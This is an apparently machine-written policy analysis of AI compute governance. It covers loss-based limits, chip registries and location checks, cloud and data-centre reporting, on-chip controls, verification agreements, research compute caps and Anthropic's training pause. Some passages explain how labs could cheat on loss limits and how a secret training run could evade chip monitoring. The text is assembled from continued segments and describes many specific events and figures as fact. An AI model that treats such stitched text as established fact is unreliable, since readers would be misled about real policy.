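Rules based on a company's spending cover the research that goes into better software, which rules based on run size leave out. They also clearly separate large companies from small ones. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, while developing DeepSeek-V3 may have cost $25 million to $58 million in total. A threshold of $1 billion a year would exempt nearly every startup, but it would probably have exempted DeepSeek as well. Revenue is easier to check than research spending, but a lab with rich investors and no product would escape a revenue test.

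### Common limits on loss

Pachocki proposed his "common limits" in the post that included OpenAI's loss curve. Developers would commit not to cross a given level, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

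Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. If loss keeps falling at the 0.156 a year that METR measured, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that and 0.68 after about four. The labs would have to agree on a limit very quickly for it to apply before then.

Unlike a FLOP threshold, a loss limit does not become weaker as pretraining software improves. If a new method reaches a loss of 0.70 with a sixth of the compute, the model still counts as having reached 0.70. Tenobrus of METR, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, was unsure that loss is exactly the right measure, but preferred it to compute because gains in compute efficiency seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

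Labs would first have to measure loss in the same way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. The remedy is to measure loss per character:

loss per character = loss per token × number of tokens / number of characters

Suppose one lab cuts a text of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.8 per token, while another cuts it into 400 tokens and has a loss of 0.5 per token. Both have a loss of 0.2 per character, so they predict the text equally well. Achiam, Shavit and their colleague Boaz Barak replied that adjusting for token size was not hard, and that OpenAI had not made a specific proposal. They are right about the arithmetic, but the labs would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

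Kaplan agrees that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it alone as a limit. In Lorica's summary of the argument, such a limit would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Labs could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. And a lab can change its loss without changing the finished model much, as Kaplan's learning rate example showed.

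History supports the objection about reinforcement learning. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly three years of progress, including o1 and o3. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers directly, and labs under a limit would probably put much more effort into post-training than these developers did.

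Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a lab could cheat. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in training. The three authors also worry that if pretraining methods kept improving at 6× a year during a one-year limit, a lab could multiply its effective compute by six when the limit ended, without buying more chips. A thief who stole the unused methods could do the same before the limit ended.

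They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because delay is useful even if labs later recover some of the lost progress. They would like it much more if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. That addition is sensible but would be much harder to enforce than a limit on the models themselves.

### Matching the rule to the bottleneck

A FLOP threshold works best if labs can advance only by training larger models. Few developers can then reach the frontier, and a threshold that rises with the largest training runs will identify them. If labs can use better data and pretraining methods in place of more chips, a threshold based on loss is more suitable, because it applies however a lab reached that loss. If the gains come from post-training or distillation, only a test of the finished model will detect them.

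If the scarce input is computing power for research, or the people who direct it, the rule should apply to the company instead of the model. The evidence from 2026 fits this case best, since final runs took a small part of the labs' compute and Anthropic's leading position did not depend on crossing 10^26 FLOP with every model. A workable law could use spending to determine which companies it covers and capability tests to determine what they must do about each model. It could keep a FLOP threshold as an easy way to notice a developer nobody was watching.

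California is moving partly in this direction. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. They are not yet law, and capping recursive self-improvement requires a measure that no FLOP threshold provides. One candidate is the share of AI research done by AI, which Anthropic has begun to publish and plans to let outside evaluators monitor from inside the company.

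## Controlling chips, data centres and research computing

Compute thresholds rely on developers to report their own training runs. Hardware controls can also catch developers who report nothing, because even a secret project needs chips, a building and electricity. Most such controls were still proposals in December 2026.

### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would list every advanced AI chip with its serial number, owner and location. Makers would enter each chip when they sold it, and owners would report resales and breakdowns. In the 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yo Shavit proposed that inspectors check random samples of chips. If someone has diverted m of N registered chips, a sample of n finds at least one missing with probability

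1 − (1 − m/N)^n

If 32,000 of 20 million registered chips have been diverted, inspectors need to sample only about 1,900 for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 3,200 have been diverted, they need to sample about 19,000, which is still practical. Innocent losses are a bigger problem. If owners scrap one chip in a thousand without reporting it, the sample of 19,000 will include about 19 scrapped chips and only about three diverted ones. Sampling also can't find smuggled chips that were never registered.

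Location checks would let officials find some missing chips without a visit. A trusted server sends a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

distance in km ≤ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing can't reply to a server in Singapore in less than 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but not closer. This location check fails if someone extracts the chip's key, and a chip that is offline doesn't reply at all, so officials would have to treat a missing reply as a warning.

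Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional location software. The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory for export-controlled chips. It was still a bill in early December 2026, when *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed it as one of three bills that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports.

Both measures work best if progress requires a great many chips. A registry that misses one chip in a thousand would still reveal a project that needs a tenth of the world's supply, but it could miss one that needs a ten-thousandth.

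### Customer checks by cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so cloud companies are well placed to notice large projects. They can verify who a customer is and who owns it, much as banks do. Without reading the customer's files, they can also see how many chips the customer uses, for how long, and how much data passes between the chips.

The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training large models. The export rule of November 2026 is narrower and applies from about 760 H100s in one data centre. Five data centres could each supply 640 chips without reaching that threshold. Pretraining one model across all five would be slow, but reinforcement learning is easier to split up because each site can run its own attempts at a task.

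Customer checks therefore work only if an important project rents many chips in one place, or if cloud companies share their records. They also do not cover companies that own their chips, such as Google.

### Data-centre reporting

Owners of large data centres could report their chips, power use and main customers to the government. Officials could compare the reports with electricity records and satellite images.

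The revoked US executive order of 2023 set a threshold for clusters of 10^20 operations per second, which equals about 50,000 H100s if one counts 8-bit operations, or 100,000 if one counts 16-bit operations. A cluster well below that size could therefore have reached the order's threshold for models, 10^26 FLOP, in a training run of about three months.

The European Union already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance. That is roughly 400 H100s at about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so the rule applies even to very small sites. But the reports cover energy and water, not which models anyone is training. To be useful for AI policy, they would also have to cover the chips and their users.

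### Mechanisms built into chips

A government could also require chips to enforce rules themselves. Researchers have proposed three main designs:

- **Attestation:** the chip signs a record of the software it is running, which an inspector can check later.
- **Licensing:** the chip works for a set number of operations, then needs a new signed permit.
- **Connection limits:** the chip exchanges data quickly only with a fixed group of others, which hampers large training runs but allows customer service.

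Connection limits are based on the assumption that training needs one tightly linked cluster. They would be less effective against reinforcement learning, and even less so if developers learn to train across distant sites. Attestation is more flexible because it can apply to experiments as well as final runs.

No government had made any of these designs a general requirement by late 2026. Nvidia opposes kill switches, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Foreign buyers also worry about them. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip.

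Old chips are another problem. World computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, if every new chip had such a mechanism from now on, chips without one would still make up about 9% of capacity after two years. That would be some 20 million H100-equivalents, less whatever had worn out, which is far more than a secret project needs.

### Agreements verified by counting chips

International agreements could combine all these measures. In 2026, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing AI, loosely modelled on intermediate-range missile treaties, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The leading labs would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic was sincere.

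The comparison with missiles mainly shows how much harder chips are to count. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under their 1987 treaty, while the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Better software also makes old chips more useful, so a number of uncounted chips that is safe this year may not be safe next year.

Two detailed proposals deal with this differently. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, proposed an agreement that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and research that makes dangerous AI easier to build. It would also require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100s. Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would instead let monitored development continue and make algorithmic advances public. According to backslashN's summary of the reasoning,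 publication would be safe because officials would be watching every cluster large enough to use the advances.

Neither the United States nor China had agreed to anything of the kind by December 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praised a new hotline between them for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline doesn't involve counting chips.

### Detecting a run of 10^26 FLOP

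How well could inspectors find a secret training run? Suppose each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 40% of its 16-bit peak. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) then takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

If software becomes ten times as efficient, the same result takes about 3,200 H100-equivalents. The table shows each cluster's share of the world's total, which Epoch AI estimates was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026. The last two columns show how long it would take software to improve enough for a hidden cluster of that size to do in 90 days what now takes 10^26 FLOP.

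| Hidden H100s | Share of world stock | Power | Wait if software improves 6× a year | Wait if it improves 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.16% | 40 megawatts | None | None |
| 3,200 | 0.016% | 4 megawatts | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 320 | 0.0016% | 0.4 megawatts | 2.6 years | 6.6 years |

A 40-megawatt site is fairly conspicuous, but a 4-megawatt site looks like many ordinary corporate data centres. By the central estimate of the Center for a New American Security, smugglers brought more than 40 times as many chips into China in 2024 as the smaller site would need. A developer willing to take a year could finish the more efficient run with even fewer chips, about 800 H100s, which is close to the level at which the November export rule starts to apply.

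A run is also easy to hide inside a lab that inspectors already know about. Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still miss a run that used 32,000 chips, less than 2% of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

On 5 December 2026, backslashN argued that Anthropic's disclosure about training compute was very bad news for agreements like Plan A. If most Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, unmonitored chips may soon be dangerous or may be already. Another LessWrong user, 2001zhaozhao, drew the milder conclusion that secret projects are easier than the plan assumed, so a pause can't last as long. Plan A would make this worse by letting secret projects use every published improvement.

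Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He estimates that even with the new methods of 2026, a model like Fable 5 still needs about 10^26 FLOP, and stronger models need more. That leaves some time, but a fixed amount of unmonitored computing power still becomes more dangerous every year. The argument of 5 December is right about agreements that count only large clusters and don't restrict software research.

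### What a secret project needs for research

The calculation covers only the final run, so it applies to a project that already knows how to train the model. A project that has to develop its own methods also needs chips for experiments. If the final run uses 3,200 chips for 90 days and takes 9.6% of R&D compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the project needs the equivalent of about 33,000 chips for 90 days in total. That is as many as the original run needed by itself. At MiniMax's share of 22.6%, the project needs about 14,000.

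Secrecy about algorithms makes chip monitoring more effective, because a project that can't copy them must do its own research on a scale that inspectors might notice. Theft and distillation would weaken this effect.

Limits on research compute could also slow software progress. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. Tadepalli concludes that the importance of experiments is a reason for rules that restrict research compute. If such rules cut software progress from 6× to 2× a year worldwide, a hidden cluster of 3,200 chips would take 3.3 years instead of 1.3 to become as useful as a 32,000-chip cluster is now.

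The best evidence against relying on research compute limits is Barnett's finding that many pretraining innovations needed very little compute. Such limits would slow the discovery of these methods much less than they would slow the large tests that show which methods work at scale.

### Telling research from customer service

A regulator who limits research compute has to know how labs use their chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every restriction on AI research needs this information, because a lab could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

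The project's proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would have each lab keep a database of everything its chips do. Example entries on the proposal's website record the chip-hours, chip type, user, model, data and kind of work, such as research, customer service or monitoring for misuse. The lab would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

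Auditors could start by comparing total chip-hours with the number of chips the lab owns or rents. They could then check whether the work labelled as serving customers matches paying accounts, bills and the number of tokens those customers received. For a sample of training jobs, they could rerun a small part of each and check whether the result matches the lab's record. Unlike serving customers, training updates the model's weights, and it makes chips exchange far more data.

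Some work is harder to classify:

- In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at tasks look like answers to customers.
- A lab can serve customers and later train on their conversations. The example disclosure lists this traffic separately, at 2% of the lab's compute.
- Some customers don't allow the lab to keep their data, which leaves auditors less to inspect.
- Employees may use a model to write either research code or code for the company's website.
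- An experiment meant to make a model safer can also make it more capable.

Dean and Larsen concede that a lab determined to cheat could defeat basic logging, but say that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a lab's total compute, the error for OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have been about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three secret runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Audits this accurate could show that a lab had greatly reduced its research, but not that it had stopped a particular project.

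In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. Audited accounts of computing power are at least a concrete answer, but as of December no law required labs to publish them.

### What a cap on research would do

In Dean and Larsen's example, a lab with no cap uses 66% of its compute for research that makes its models more capable. A cap on that share would shift much of the compute to customers, safety research and safeguards against misuse. The project roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI research.

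Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. With labour unchanged, software progress falls by about 49% in the Cobb–Douglas model and 63% in the strong-complements model. If AI does all the research, running on those same chips, software progress falls by 77%.

The effect would wear off because the cap is a percentage. A lab whose total compute grows 4× a year will have as many research chips as before after

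log 4.4 / log 4 ≈ 1.07 years

It would still be behind where it would have been without a cap. But to hold research compute steady, regulators would have to set the limit in chip-hours or keep lowering the percentage.

A cap on research compute would leave labs with more chips for paying customers, so they should accept it more readily than a limit on total compute. But it would shrink the American lead if China did not adopt one too. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues the United States could slow down and stay ahead because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American labs cut research compute by a factor of 4.4 and Chinese labs cut nothing, the American advantage in research compute would fall to about two to one. Parrack acknowledges that the argument could fail if China pooled its chips and the United States didn't, or if export controls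 broke down. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so wants an agreement with China.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which a cap on capability research adds little. A lab can free chips for safety research by serving customers less, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, or by doing less capability research, which delays them. In the baseline case, moving chips from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. The result depends on how quickly extra computing power makes AI safer, which nobody can measure well. If safety research needs time more than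 chips, slowing capability research would reduce risk more than it does in Gan's baseline.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

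In the AI Futures Project's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by much less, a median of two to three days, though the project thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The reason is that Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff and AI systems keep finding better methods, and the chips reserved for the run can do other work. If software improves 6× a year, a run that starts six weeks late begins with software about 23% more efficient. The main loss is that the new model arrives later to help with research. Suppose it would have made research 6% faster. Having it 42 days late then costs

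42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

of progress. The 6% is invented, but it shows how a six-week pause can shrink to a few days. The backlog of research that gw thinks OpenAI built up while its pretraining stalled may be a real example of the same effect.

If progress came mainly from larger training runs, the delay would be closer to the full six weeks. The pause could also be worthwhile even if it barely delays capabilities, because it could allow security to be improved before there is a model to steal.

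Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if it stayed in place throughout. In Lifland's estimates, even the 14-day version causes a longer delay than the training pause, because it applies to every new AI model and slows the research itself.

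elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps on research compute about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period brings longer-term benefits. All these estimates come from people who favour slowing AI and expect AI to speed up its own development greatly. The ranking is more believable than the exact delays, because it follows from whether each measure leaves research running.

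### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of each company's board. The article mentions no limit on computing power and no duty for labs to disclose how they use it, even though Nvidia, the largest chip designer, signed the accord.

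The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. Its outside auditors could check a lab's computing records if the companies agree to this when they meet to set standards.

### Which measures work in which case

In the table, chips are scarce if labs advance mainly by adding chips to training runs. Software is scarce if they advance through ideas that need few chips to develop and use. Labs need both together if finding good ideas takes many experiments.

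| Measure | Chips scarce | Software scarce | Both needed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and location checks | Strong, since large diversions are hard to hide | Weak, since a few thousand missing chips are enough | Useful against projects that can't copy others' methods |
| Cloud customer checks | Strong for labs that rent | Weak, since customers can stay small | Useful if providers add up a customer's experiments |
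| Data-centre reporting | Strong | Weak | Useful if reports cover how owners use their chips |
| Mechanisms in chips | Strong once few older chips remain | Weak | Useful if they cover experiments as well as final runs |
| Agreement based on chip counts | Could last for years | Weakens quickly as software improves | Lasts longer if it also limits research |
| Cap on research compute | Modest, since final runs matter more | Weak | Strong, but a percentage cap needs regular tightening |
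| Six-week pause in one training run | Delay of up to about six weeks | Delay of days | Delay of days if research continues |
| Waiting period before new models do research | Modest | Useful if AI supplies many of the ideas | Useful, and more so as AI does more of the research |
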